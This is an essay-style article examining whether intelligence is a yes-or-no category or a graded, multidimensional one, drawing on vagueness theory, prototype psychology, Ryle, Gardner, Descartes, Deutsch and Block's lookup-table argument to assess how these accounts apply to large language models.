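# Is intelligence a yes-or-no category? Graded and multidimensional accounts, and what they imply for AI systems

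## What it means to call intelligence a yes-or-no matter

Intelligence has no agreed definition, though researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly take it to be the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. In everyday speech, the word often works as a label that applies to some things, such as dogs, and not to others, such as stones. A category like this is binary, meaning that it has no degrees and no borderline cases where it is unclear whether the word applies. On other accounts, intelligence comes in degrees or consists of several abilities that can vary separately. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made the choice between these accounts a matter of current debate. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to answer questions and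 carry out tasks.

Arguments about whether AI systems are intelligent tend to follow the same pattern, which the cognitive scientist Luc Beaudoin describes in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*. One person lists what the systems can do, such as write software, compose prose and pass examinations. Another replies that they only predict text, lack consciousness and understand nothing. When people tell Beaudoin that AI isn't really intelligent, he asks how they define intelligence and what theory of it they are using. They sometimes give a definition but almost never a theory.

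In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof, on their definition, has to give people insight and understanding, and they think this one gives none. Their objection concerns the word "proof", but it resembles the argument of sceptics about machine intelligence, who accept that a system performed well but deny that its performance counts as intelligence.

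Experts also disagree about whether AI is intelligent. Sara Talpos asked five of them for the magazine Undark, and *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (Antipov, 2026) summarises their replies. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar defines intelligence as learning from data and adapting to one's surroundings, and she sees no reason not to call AI systems intelligent, since they do both. The linguist Emily Bender does not call them intelligent, arguing that skill in arranging words does not prove a grasp of their meaning. Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, gives the example of a broken dishwasher. ChatGPT can explain the repair and say which red button to press. If the machine turns out to have two red buttons, a person will look it over and probably work out which one to press, but it is far from clear that ChatGPT could. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that there is a single ability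 called intelligence.

More evidence may not settle whether a system is intelligent, because people change the standard as the evidence comes in. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes several such shifts. For example, chess lost much of its standing as a test of thinking after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a small study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As they came to recognise the formal competence of AI systems, they drew sharper boundaries around what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. In *AI Doesn't Fit in a Box, and Neither Should Brains* (2026), the AI consultant Tim Dasey calls such shifts a defence of human exclusivity. That may be true of some people, but Deep Blue could only play chess, which was a good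 reason to conclude that chess had been a poor test.

### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "intelligence is binary" can make at least four claims:

- The sharp-boundary claim: the word "intelligent" either clearly applies or clearly fails to apply to each thing, with no borderline cases.
- The difference-in-kind claim: intelligent things have something, perhaps a mechanism or a way of being organised, that unintelligent things lack altogether.
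- The single-scale claim: every mind has a place on one scale from less to more intelligent, and a line across that scale divides the intelligent from the rest.
- The cut-off claim: people can usefully choose a line for some purpose, whether or not nature contains one.

A property can come in degrees and still have a real break in it. Height and temperature both vary smoothly. No particular centimetre marks the start of tallness, and a tall person has nothing that a short person lacks altogether. But when water reaches 100°C at sea level, it turns to vapour, which behaves quite differently from the liquid. So showing that intelligence is a matter of degree does not yet show that there is no difference in kind.

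Athletic ability is hard to put on a single scale. A sprinter, a marathon runner and a weightlifter are all athletic, but there is no fixed way to weigh speed against strength, so there may be no answer to which of them is the most athletic. The age of majority, by contrast, is a sharp line because a legislature drew it. England and Wales lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1970. Eighteen-year-olds did not change in kind that year, but the law needed a line somewhere both before and after.

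Writers on AI combine the four claims differently and sometimes slide from one to another. Dasey argues that no bright line separates a hill from a mountain, that debating whether a bean bag is "really" a chair is pointless, and that "is AI intelligent or not?" is malformed for the same reason. He also places plants, insects, mammals and people along a continuum of intelligence. His examples of hills and chairs are evidence against a sharp boundary (philosophers have written extensively about vague words of this kind). They don't settle whether an abrupt change, like boiling, occurs somewhere between plants and people. They also don't show that all four groups belong on one continuum. That is the single-scale claim without its dividing line, and it needs a separate argument.

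Interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane rejects any scale with a distinguished philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. But he accepts that particular actions and thoughts can be called intelligent or unintelligent. For Crane, we use the word to evaluate a performance in its context, much as we use "rational", and not to name a hidden property for science to uncover.

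Beaudoin also rejects the single scale, but he keeps differences in kind. In *Beyond “Is AI Intelligent?”* he argues that a system able to evaluate and redirect its own planning has a layer of organisation that other planners lack, and so differs from them in more than the amount of reflection it does. He also accepts chosen cut-offs, noting in *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?* that a clinician has to decide whether a patient can give informed consent, and a licensing authority whether someone can drive safely. Anyone who claims a difference in kind does, however, have to say what the difference is. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) complained that most of the experts in the Undark interviews call human and machine intelligence fundamentally different without explaining what makes them so.

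Much discussion of the future of AI assumes the single-scale claim. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call it the linear model and argue against it. The model places "narrow" systems such as chess programs below people and superintelligence above them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, is level with people. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" also depend on the model, because exponential growth in intelligence requires a scale on which every system has a place. Announcements that AGI has arrived require a threshold, which may be a point on this supposed scale or simply a cut-off that somebody chose.

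### Degrees, dimensions and profiles

A property is graded if one thing can have more of it than another. It is multidimensional if it is made up of several abilities that can vary separately. A profile is the list of a system's scores on each of those abilities, side by side and uncombined. Suppose that a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems, covers three abilities and marks each out of 100. Three invented systems take it:

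| System | Writing | Planning | Finding its way round a strange building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Birch | 30 | 55 | 85 |
| Cedar | 20 | 40 | 5 |

Each column is graded, since Alder writes better than Birch, and Birch better than Cedar. The table as a whole is multidimensional, and the row 90, 60, 10 is Alder's profile. Cedar clearly ranks last because it trails the other two on every ability. Ranking Alder and Birch is harder because Alder leads on two abilities, while Birch leads on the third by a wide margin. We can't tell from the scores which of them is more intelligent until we decide how much each ability counts.

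A report can give both a profile and a total. The current Wechsler test for adults, a standard IQ test, yields separate scores for five broad abilities and combines some of its subtests into a single Full Scale IQ, according to Beaudoin. A profile can also contain yes-or-no entries. If Cedar could not move at all, its score of 5 would be misleading, and "cannot move" would be a better entry.

The common working definition of intelligence suggests that it comes in degrees. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter worded it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, though accounts differ on what else is required. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a similar definition for general intelligence, adding that the system must use information to reach its goals. They argue that even the simplest such system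 will succeed in some environments, and that no finite system could achieve every goal in every environment. People, for example, would fail at almost everything they planned to do in the deep sea or interstellar space. General intelligence in this sense is therefore a matter of degree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it "massively multidimensional" because there are so many goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them.

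The definition covers only a system's results, not how it gets them, and this limit matters for the dispute over LLMs. Beaudoin imagines two systems that plan equally well. One represents several possible futures, compares them and revises its plan when circumstances change, while the other has learned statistical regularities that produce equally good answers. Under the working definition, they are equally intelligent. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) asks whether LLMs reason as people do or just produce text that looks like reasoning, and adds that the answer determines how far we can trust them. Much of the second person's list in the ordinary dispute, including understanding and consciousness, concerns what happens inside the system. Someone can accept every item on that list and still call the system highly intelligent in Legg and Hutter's sense.

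"AI" is itself a loose term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it covers programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, translate, recommend products and generate text, and she denies that these form a coherent set of technologies. A verdict on whether "AI" is intelligent would have to cover all of them.

### Realists and pluralists

Many of these disagreements stem from a further one about whether intelligence is one thing or many. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two camps. Realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence is many processes with no common measure, that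 each can be understood only in the setting that shaped it, and that ranking an octopus against a chatbot is impossible or meaningless.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the name "realist" combines two ideas, that intelligence really exists and that it is one thing. A person could believe in several real intelligences. They also present the camps as the ends of a spectrum, where a researcher in between might believe in one underlying process but test each ability separately because no universal measure works yet.

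Neither camp has to treat intelligence as binary. A realist needs a ranking but not a cut-off. A pluralist gives up the ranking but can still accept differences in kind, or a cut-off that a regulator sets for one task. Oldenburg and colleagues describe an awkward consequence of pluralism. If every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies, and the word no longer helps us distinguish between them.

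The two camps can interpret the same system in opposite ways. GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023, did well in many unrelated fields but badly at long-term planning. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues took its breadth as a sign of general ability, called it an early and incomplete AGI, and attributed its failures to missing components that engineers could supply. Pluralists would say the breadth shows that a huge body of text contains usable patterns about almost everything, and the failures show that pattern matching is the wrong kind of process for long-term planning. Oldenburg and colleagues use Mitchell as their example of a pluralist here, but the article they cite was published in 2021, two years before GPT-4. It warns generally against treating each narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence, which it likens, borrowing an engineer's joke, to saying that the first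 monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that such disputes are not merely empirical, because each side has its own idea of what counts as evidence. That seems too strong for the systems' failures, because further training can test whether they are permanent. If training removes them, the pluralist was wrong to call those failures permanent, and if they survive every attempt, the realist has to explain why. It is harder to draw a conclusion from the systems' breadth, because a system that improves at everything might have one growing capacity or many separate ones that the same training improved together.

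## Whether the word "intelligent" has a boundary

The standard argument against sharp boundaries is the sorites paradox. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap. But if you repeat that reasoning often enough, you end up calling a single grain a heap.

To apply the argument to intelligence, imagine a long series that starts with a person and passes through a crow and an insect to a thermostat. Imaginary creatures and machines fill the gaps, so that each thing is only very slightly less intelligent than the one before it. The argument then runs as follows:

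1. The person is intelligent.
2. If anything in the series is intelligent, so is the next thing along.
3. Therefore, by applying premise 2 again and again, the thermostat is intelligent.

The argument also works in the other direction. A thermostat is not intelligent, and something only very slightly more intelligent than an unintelligent thing is not intelligent either, so people are not intelligent. Both conclusions are absurd, which suggests that premise 2 is false. The linguist Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, shows that the same premise can be built from adjectives, nouns, verbs and phrases such as "near the ocean". These expressions share tolerance, which van Rooij, in *Vagueness and linguistics*, explains as insensitivity to small changes in the things they describe. But if the premise is false, then by ordinary logic the series contains two neighbours, one intelligent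 and the other not, that we could barely tell apart.

Philosophers have several replies. Epistemicists think the series has an exact last intelligent thing, but that nobody can find out which it is. Supervaluationists consider every reasonable way of making the word precise. The person counts as intelligent on all of them and the thermostat on none, so both verdicts are settled, while things in the middle count as intelligent on only some. Contextualists think the boundary moves as we look for it, so it never falls between the two neighbours we are comparing. All three replies let us deny that the thermostat is intelligent, but none supports the sharp-boundary claim, which requires the word to clearly apply or clearly fail to apply in every case. Even the epistemicist reply doesn't meet that requirement, because nobody can know where its boundary lies.

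The argument also depends on such a series existing. Evolution supplies much of it, since a chain of generations, each very like the last, connects people and crows to their common ancestor. We have to imagine the machines that would fill the gap between insects and thermostats. A harder problem is that "slightly less intelligent" presupposes a ranking, which opponents of the single-scale claim reject. They could build the series from small physical changes instead, for example by removing one nerve cell at a time. Premise 2 would then mean that a single cell never makes the difference between being intelligent and not. That is partly a claim about brains, and it could be false if there is an abrupt change somewhere in the series, as there is when heated water boils. So the sorites can't show that intelligence involves no difference in kind, because in this form it assumes there is none.

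### Bean bags and categorical thinking

Dasey's argument in *AI Doesn't Fit in a Box, and Neither Should Brains* is a looser version of the sorites paradox. He tries to define a chair, but requiring four legs and a seat excludes bar stools, and counting anything people sit on includes rocks and floors. After considering other cases, such as bean bags and tree stumps, he concludes that "chair" covers examples with varying degrees of "chairness". He thinks "intelligence" works the same way, and that any line between plants and people would be arbitrary.

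Dasey blames the demand for a yes or no on what he calls categorical thinking, the habit of putting firm boundaries around concepts that have none. He thinks schools encourage it. Facts have clear boundaries and are easy to test, so teachers spend their time on them, and pupils get little practice with ideas that come in degrees. He also thinks the habit does harm, because people who insist that AI isn't "really" intelligent tend to discount what it can do, while employers ask only whether it does the work well and cheaply. He accepts that we have to pick one word or another when we speak, but regards this as an imperfection of language.

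Not every possible line would be "arbitrary". Someone who counted the floor as a chair but excluded armchairs would be wrong, and Dasey himself says that some things are definitely chairs. His comparison works only if AI is a borderline case of intelligence, as a bean bag is a borderline case of a chair. But neither he nor his critics treated AI as borderline. He had called it "highly intelligent" in an earlier post, and he wrote the essay because readers objected that it was nowhere near intelligent.

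People tend to hesitate over a real borderline case, like the bean bag, or to agree that it doesn't much matter which word they use. Nobody did either in that exchange about AI, and in such arguments each side is often quite sure of its answer. This suggests that they are applying different standards, each of which may give a fairly clear answer. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers have described those standards differently.

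### Intelligent for a crow

"Intelligent" is a gradable adjective, as "tall" is. We can say "very intelligent", "more intelligent than" and "intelligent enough to". In one of the two main analyses that Kennedy describes, an adjective of this kind relates a thing to a degree on a scale. Kim is tall to degree *d* if Kim's height is at least *d*. "Taller" then compares two heights:

*x* is taller than *y* if height(*x*) > height(*y*).

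The plain word "tall" needs a standard to measure against, and the context supplies it, often through a comparison class, *C*, such as basketball players or six-year-olds:

*x* is tall, for a *C*, if height(*x*) ≥ standard(*C*).

"Tall" is vague because nothing fixes the standard for being tall to the millimetre. "Taller" avoids this vagueness because it compares two heights without needing a standard. Kennedy gives the example of two people standing against a wall marked with heights. If they measure 1.75 and 1.5 metres, we can call them "the tall one" and "the short one", even if neither is tall for an adult. If they measure 1.75 and 1.745 metres, we can call the first "the taller one" but not "the tall one".

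Whether we call something intelligent depends on what we compare it with. A crow can be intelligent for a bird, and an intelligent six-year-old may know less than an unintelligent adult. People can also change the comparison class without saying so. Dasey's critics listed things AI could not do, including proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which resisted mathematicians for more than three centuries. He replied that they were comparing AI with the brightest people in history, and suspected that they would apply a lower standard to another human being. Two people who agree on everything a chatbot can do may therefore disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one compares it with the average adult and the other with a great mathematician. They could settle that disagreement by naming the comparison class.

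Some gradable adjectives have sharp boundaries. A door can be more or less open, but a door that stands a millimetre ajar is already open, so a word that admits of degrees need not be vague. "Intelligent" usually behaves like "tall", as in "an intelligent student", but in "intelligent life" it seems closer to "open". An astronomer who found a civilisation on another planet would call it intelligent life even if its inhabitants were somewhat less intelligent than humans. If any amount of intelligence above zero is enough, the boundary falls at zero, and we need to know which things have none. On the broad definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use, any system that uses information to reach goals has some intelligence. A thermostat might qualify by that standard, and we would learn very little by calling an AI system intelligent.

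The other complication is that height has only one dimension. Kennedy claims that comparatives are sharp for words like "tall", but doubts that they are for "clever" and "good", which combine several dimensions. If two systems are each better at different things, "more intelligent than" may have borderline cases too.

### Resemblance to an ideal person

Psychologists have another explanation of why words such as "chair" resist definition. In the 1970s Rosch and Mervis argued that many categories have no set of features that every member shares. Instead, each member shares some features with some of the others, a pattern called family resemblance, and the most typical members share the most. They also invented categories and found that people learned and identified the typical items in them more easily. A prototype is the typical or ideal case with which people compare everything else.

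Ulric Neisser applied this idea to intelligence in 1979. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) summarises his view as saying that we consider people intelligent to the extent that they resemble our idea of an intelligent person. If so, no single feature makes someone intelligent, and there is no fixed degree of resemblance above which a person counts as intelligent.

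The main evidence comes from three experiments that Robert Sternberg and three colleagues published in 1981. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), an earlier technical report, describes the design. In the first experiment, the researchers asked people in a college library, at a supermarket entrance and in a railway station to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, laypeople and experts on intelligence rated the listed behaviours. The laypeople also rated themselves and took an IQ test. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent they were.

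Laypeople and experts had similar prototypes. The laypeople's ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem; verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well; and social competence, such as admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. Participants used these prototypes to judge themselves and the fictitious people. Those who described themselves as closer to the ideal tended to score higher on the IQ test.

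In a follow-up, Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and a group of laypeople, to rate from 1 to 9 how characteristic various behaviours were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Raters within each group agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 0.96 (1 is perfect consistency). Fewer than half of the professors returned the questionnaire, so those who did may not have been typical.

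People who share a prototype can still disagree sharply about AI. The participants were describing an ideal person, in whom fluent speech, sound reasoning and good judgement about other people tend to occur together. An LLM converses very well and often reasons well, but it is unclear whether "accepts others for what they are" could be true of it. A crow can solve practical problems but cannot hold a conversation. Neither closely resembles the prototype, so whether someone calls it intelligent depends on which features they care about most. The prototype account also helps to explain why chatbots impressed the public more than chess programs did, since conversation is part of most people's idea of an intelligent person and chess is a small part of it at best.

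The prototype also varies between cultures. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman) notes that Western conceptions of intelligence emphasise mental speed, while some others do not. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) collects further cases. The Chewa of Zambia regard obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence, and the Luo of Kenya have four separate terms, for intelligence based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. In the Kenyan village of Usenge, where more than 95% of children have parasitic illnesses, Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well children knew and could use herbal remedies. Children who did better on that test tended to do worse on a vocabulary test in English, the language of their schooling. Many families there put little value on school, and some people might see a child's bookishness as a sign of low intelligence.

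The experiments show that people judge intelligence by resemblance, but they don't prove that the category itself has blurred edges. People find robins more typical birds than penguins, yet a penguin is still a bird. Researchers could still find a sharper category for intelligence, as zoologists did for birds. That category would have to fit both the children who know the remedies and those who know the vocabulary.

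### A word for doing something well

According to Curry, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle defined intelligence in 1945 as "a certain dispositional excellence", meaning a standing tendency to think and act correctly. Ryle did not think "intelligent" named a hidden cause. When we call a chess move clever, we credit the player with that tendency rather than guess at the mechanism in the player's head.

In Arnold's interview, Tim Crane draws on Ryle to argue that intelligence is a standard for judging thinking and can't be what makes something a thinker, since people can think unintelligently and still be thinking. We also apply this standard outside mathematics and logic, he says. Someone who reasons poorly on paper may have a sharp sense of how other people feel and handle them very well, and we call that emotional intelligence without supposing that it has a deep psychological nature. Crane regards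 reserving the word for what IQ tests measure as only a narrow stipulation. He concludes that there is no scale of intelligence, and therefore no such thing as superintelligence.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the evaluative account alone. Calling someone a good chess player is also an evaluation, yet chess ratings rank everyone from beginners to the strongest programs on one scale, because all the players are trying to win the same game. To rule out a scale of intelligence, Crane must also show that intelligent performances are too varied, and our judgements of them too dependent on context, for a single ranking. He may well be right, but someone could accept this point and still reject his account of the word.

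Curry also treats the word as evaluative, but thinks it picks out something real. He argues that to call people intelligent is to say they are better than most at solving intellectual problems that the speaker considers worth solving. Whether they can solve those problems is a plain fact, but which problems count depends on who is judging. An American teacher and an uncle in Usenge can therefore disagree about the same child without either being wrong, since the child is intelligent by the uncle's standard and unintelligent by the teacher's. Curry is writing about people, but the account extends easily to machines. A software company and an appliance repairer could reach opposite verdicts on the same chatbot for good reasons, because they have different problems in mind.

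If the evaluative account is right, "not intelligent" can mean either bad thinking or no thinking at all. A foolish investment is unintelligent because somebody thought about it badly. A stone doesn't think, so it is neither intelligent nor stupid. Crane makes a similar point about pain, which is part of our conscious life but is neither intelligent nor unintelligent. How well something thinks is a matter of degree with no sharp boundary, but whether it thinks at all may not be. Crane holds that AI systems have no minds because they have no single point of view on the world. His argument is about a difference in kind, so the vagueness of "intelligent" doesn't weaken it.

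### Symptoms in place of a definition

Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura (2024), in *Who Owns Intelligence?*, offer a way to judge candidates without defining the word first. Howard Gardner is the psychologist behind the theory of multiple intelligences, which holds that people have several distinct intellectual faculties. The method comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who listed "symptoms of the aesthetic". An epic poem has most of them and a sales bill has few or none, and when the result is mixed we wait for more evidence. Gardner and his co-authors list six symptoms of intelligence, using "species" loosely enough to cover LLMs and robots:

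- solving, or trying to solve, a problem that the species may face;
- making something that may benefit the individual, the group or the species;
- communicating information that matters for survival or for thriving;
- improving through practice, teaching or feedback;
- training other members of the species;
- showing awareness or consciousness.

For each symptom, a judge decides whether the candidate easily has it, possibly has it or lacks it, or whether nobody can tell. Gardner and colleagues conclude that many animals, possibly some plants and certainly many computational systems deserve to be called intelligent. Their evidence for plants includes goldenrod, which releases airborne chemicals that warn its neighbours of predators. A thermostat would do badly because, although it arguably solves a problem of ours, it doesn't learn, teach or communicate with other thermostats.

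The list gives sensible results at both ends of the series, but it doesn't remove the vagueness. Gardner and colleagues ask for "a reasonable sample" of the symptoms, and reasonable people could differ over whether three is enough. They also don't say how much each symptom counts, which matters most for the last one, consciousness. They warn that a computer can feign consciousness and that we should treat its claims to be conscious with caution. Someone who thinks consciousness is essential will refuse to call an LLM intelligent even if it has the other five symptoms. If someone else disagrees, the two can at least use the list to see that they differ only about consciousness.

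Gardner and colleagues also decline to use their symptoms to compare members of the same species. They might call apes more intelligent than baboons, but they won't rank one dog above another. The participants in Sternberg's experiments did almost the reverse, since they were comparing one person with another. Both are ordinary uses of the word, so "is AI intelligent?" could mean either whether AI systems belong with the kinds of thing that have intelligence, or whether they do better than most people at some range of problems. A system might pass one test and fail the other, just as a crow belongs to an intelligent species but would do badly at accounting.

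### Clear cases

The main objection to arguments from vagueness is that a category can have both blurred edges and clear cases. Dusk is neither clearly day nor clearly night, but noon is day. John Searle made this point about understanding in the 1980 paper that introduced the Chinese room, his thought experiment against machine understanding. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He also said that his car and his adding machine understood nothing. He thought his argument needed only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence.

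Searle was right that a word can apply in degrees and still clearly not apply to some things, but this doesn't tell us which things those are. He used his car as a clear negative case, and he needed a separate argument to show that a computer that converses in Chinese is another. Classifying LLMs also takes a separate argument. Gardner and colleagues think it indefensible to deny that some computational systems are intelligent, while Bender refuses to call them intelligent. Both sides treat the matter as fairly clear, and the word's vagueness gives neither a reason to change its view.

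The sharp-boundary claim is therefore false of "intelligent" as people ordinarily use it, since some insects and simple machines are borderline cases on any of these accounts. This vagueness doesn't undermine the single-scale claim, because "tall" is also vague and height is a single scale. It doesn't undermine chosen cut-offs either, since people often set them because a word is vague.

The difference-in-kind claim is also compatible with a vague word, as "alive" shows. That word has borderline cases too, since biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, Beaudoin observes that biology progressed mainly through theories of metabolism, heredity and development, rather than by debating what "life" means. Those theories describe processes that occur in a frog but not in a stone. Viruses have some of these processes and lack others,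 which explains why they are hard to classify. If intelligence also depends on particular processes, researchers would have to find them by studying how brains and machines work, and the word "intelligent" could stay as vague as it is now.

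## Arguments for a real divide between intelligent and unintelligent systems

If intelligent things differ in kind from everything else, they must have something that everything else lacks. The oldest proposal is that a mind can turn to any subject, while other things have a fixed repertoire.

### Descartes's two tests

In 1637 Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, proposed two ways to tell a person from a machine built to look and act like one. The first is language. He could imagine a machine that asked what you wanted when you touched it in one place and cried out in pain when you touched it in another. He could not imagine one that arranged its words to suit whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The second is general competence. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and its failures would show that it did not act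 from knowledge. He argued as follows:

1. Reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use in every kind of situation.
2. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts, and it needs a separate arrangement for each kind of action.
3. No machine could in practice contain enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.
4. So every machine will fail somewhere that reason would have succeeded.

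Descartes applied the same tests to animals and concluded that they have no reason at all, not merely less than people. He thought that speech takes very little reason and that members of any species vary in ability. So he argued that if apes had any reason, the best ape should be able to speak as well as the least capable child. But the best ape might have some reason, just not enough for speech.

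Premise 2 was plausible when machines were clockwork. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation without anyone rearranging its parts. A machine *U* is universal if, for every computable function *f*, there is a program *p* such that *U*(*p*, *x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*. A laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, and it can switch from playing chess to doing accounts without being rebuilt. Chatbots now also pass Descartes's first test, which requires a machine to use language only as well as the least able human speaker.

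The second test is harder to apply, because people also fail at many things. Descartes noticed that some animals outdo us at certain tasks and show no skill at others. He took this as evidence that they act by mechanism, like a clock, which measures time better than we can. AI systems are also uneven. The mathematician Thomas Bloom told Physics World in 2026 that AI seemed much better at some kinds of mathematics than at others. But most mathematicians are uneven in the same way, and people don't conclude from this that they lack reason.

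### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks a machine could have a mind but draws a line as sharp as Descartes's. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* he describes a "jump to universality". Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century calculating machine, could tabulate only one family of functions. The Analytical Engine, which he designed next but never built, could have computed anything that a modern computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks minds make a similar jump:

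1. A system that can create new explanations in the way people do can create any explanation that any mind could, just as a universal computer can run any program.
2. A system that lacks this ability is confined to a limited repertoire, however impressive.
3. People have the ability.
4. So people, and any machine that came to share the ability, differ in kind from everything else.

On this view, a person and a superintelligence could differ in speed, memory and knowledge, but not in which explanations they could eventually reach. According to *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch considers an explanation good if people can test it and can't easily vary its details without spoiling it, as with the theory of gravity. *Quantum Physicist on the AI Bottleneck*, a blog post from April 2026, reports his view that a true AI would come up with its own ideas, test them and improve them, while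 other systems repeat what they have learned.

The comparison with computers supports the argument less than it seems to. Turing defined computation exactly, which is why mathematicians can prove that a machine is universal. Nobody has an equally exact definition of explanation, so premise 1 is a conjecture. Computing also has levels of ability below universality. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can't check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets balances. If it also has a stack, a store in which it can reach only the top item, it can check the brackets but still can't compute everything that a universal machine can. With two stacks it is universal. Deutsch may be right that there is a highest class, but the machines below it differ in what they can compute. Universal machines also differ enormously in what they can do in a given time, which is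 often what people want to know when they ask how intelligent something is.

AI-produced mathematics is a good test of premise 2, because a new proof of a famous conjecture is not in anyone's repertoire. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026) lists some of the year's results. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. Anthropic published two results on code-breaking in July, and OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August. Schneier still judged the models far less capable than experienced academic mathematicians. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

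A defender of Deutsch could say that the human supplied the creative part. Alpöge did guide the approach, but by his own account Claude had far outpaced him by the end. A defender could also say that finding a proof is not the same as creating an explanation, and De Toffoli and Duede's complaint that this proof gives people no insight would support that. But the proof does well by Deutsch's own criteria, since a computer can test every line and a careless change to a line would usually break the proof.

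Other writers draw the line at the ability to create new concepts. In *What Is Creativity?*, Aschieri grants that the leading models of summer 2026 have abundant "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts. He treats as a separate question whether they have "synthetic" intelligence, which creates new concepts that are general and worthwhile. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI making a similar point, that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics.

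Very few people have founded a branch of mathematics either, so that test would exclude most of humanity from a category that Deutsch meant to include everyone. He could answer that ordinary people have the capacity even if they never use it. But then an AI system's failure to found a branch doesn't show that it lacks the capacity. To defend Deutsch's division, his supporters would have to name a kind of explanation that ordinary people can create and AI systems can't. The results of 2026 have made that harder, at least in mathematics.

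### Block's lookup table

Someone could argue that a machine that can do everything a person does is still not intelligent, because of how it does it. Block gave the best-known argument for this position in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, and set aside the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. He argued against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say.

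Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. They might base the replies on what his Aunt Bertha would say. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is up. Block's argument is then:

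1. The machine can reply as sensibly as a person to anything the judge might type.
2. The machine has no intelligence at all. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

He supports premise 2 with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, so none of the skill is his. In the same way, if Block's machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

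The table would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is about 10⁸⁰. Block took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences in an hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so its size depends only on the judge's 50 turns. It would still need (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches.

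McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculated the size of the table more carefully. He assumed that the judge could type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, and estimated that there were 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages. A table covering fifty exchanges would then need more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ entries. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the error doesn't affect his point.) The observable universe has room for only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, each far smaller than any known particle.

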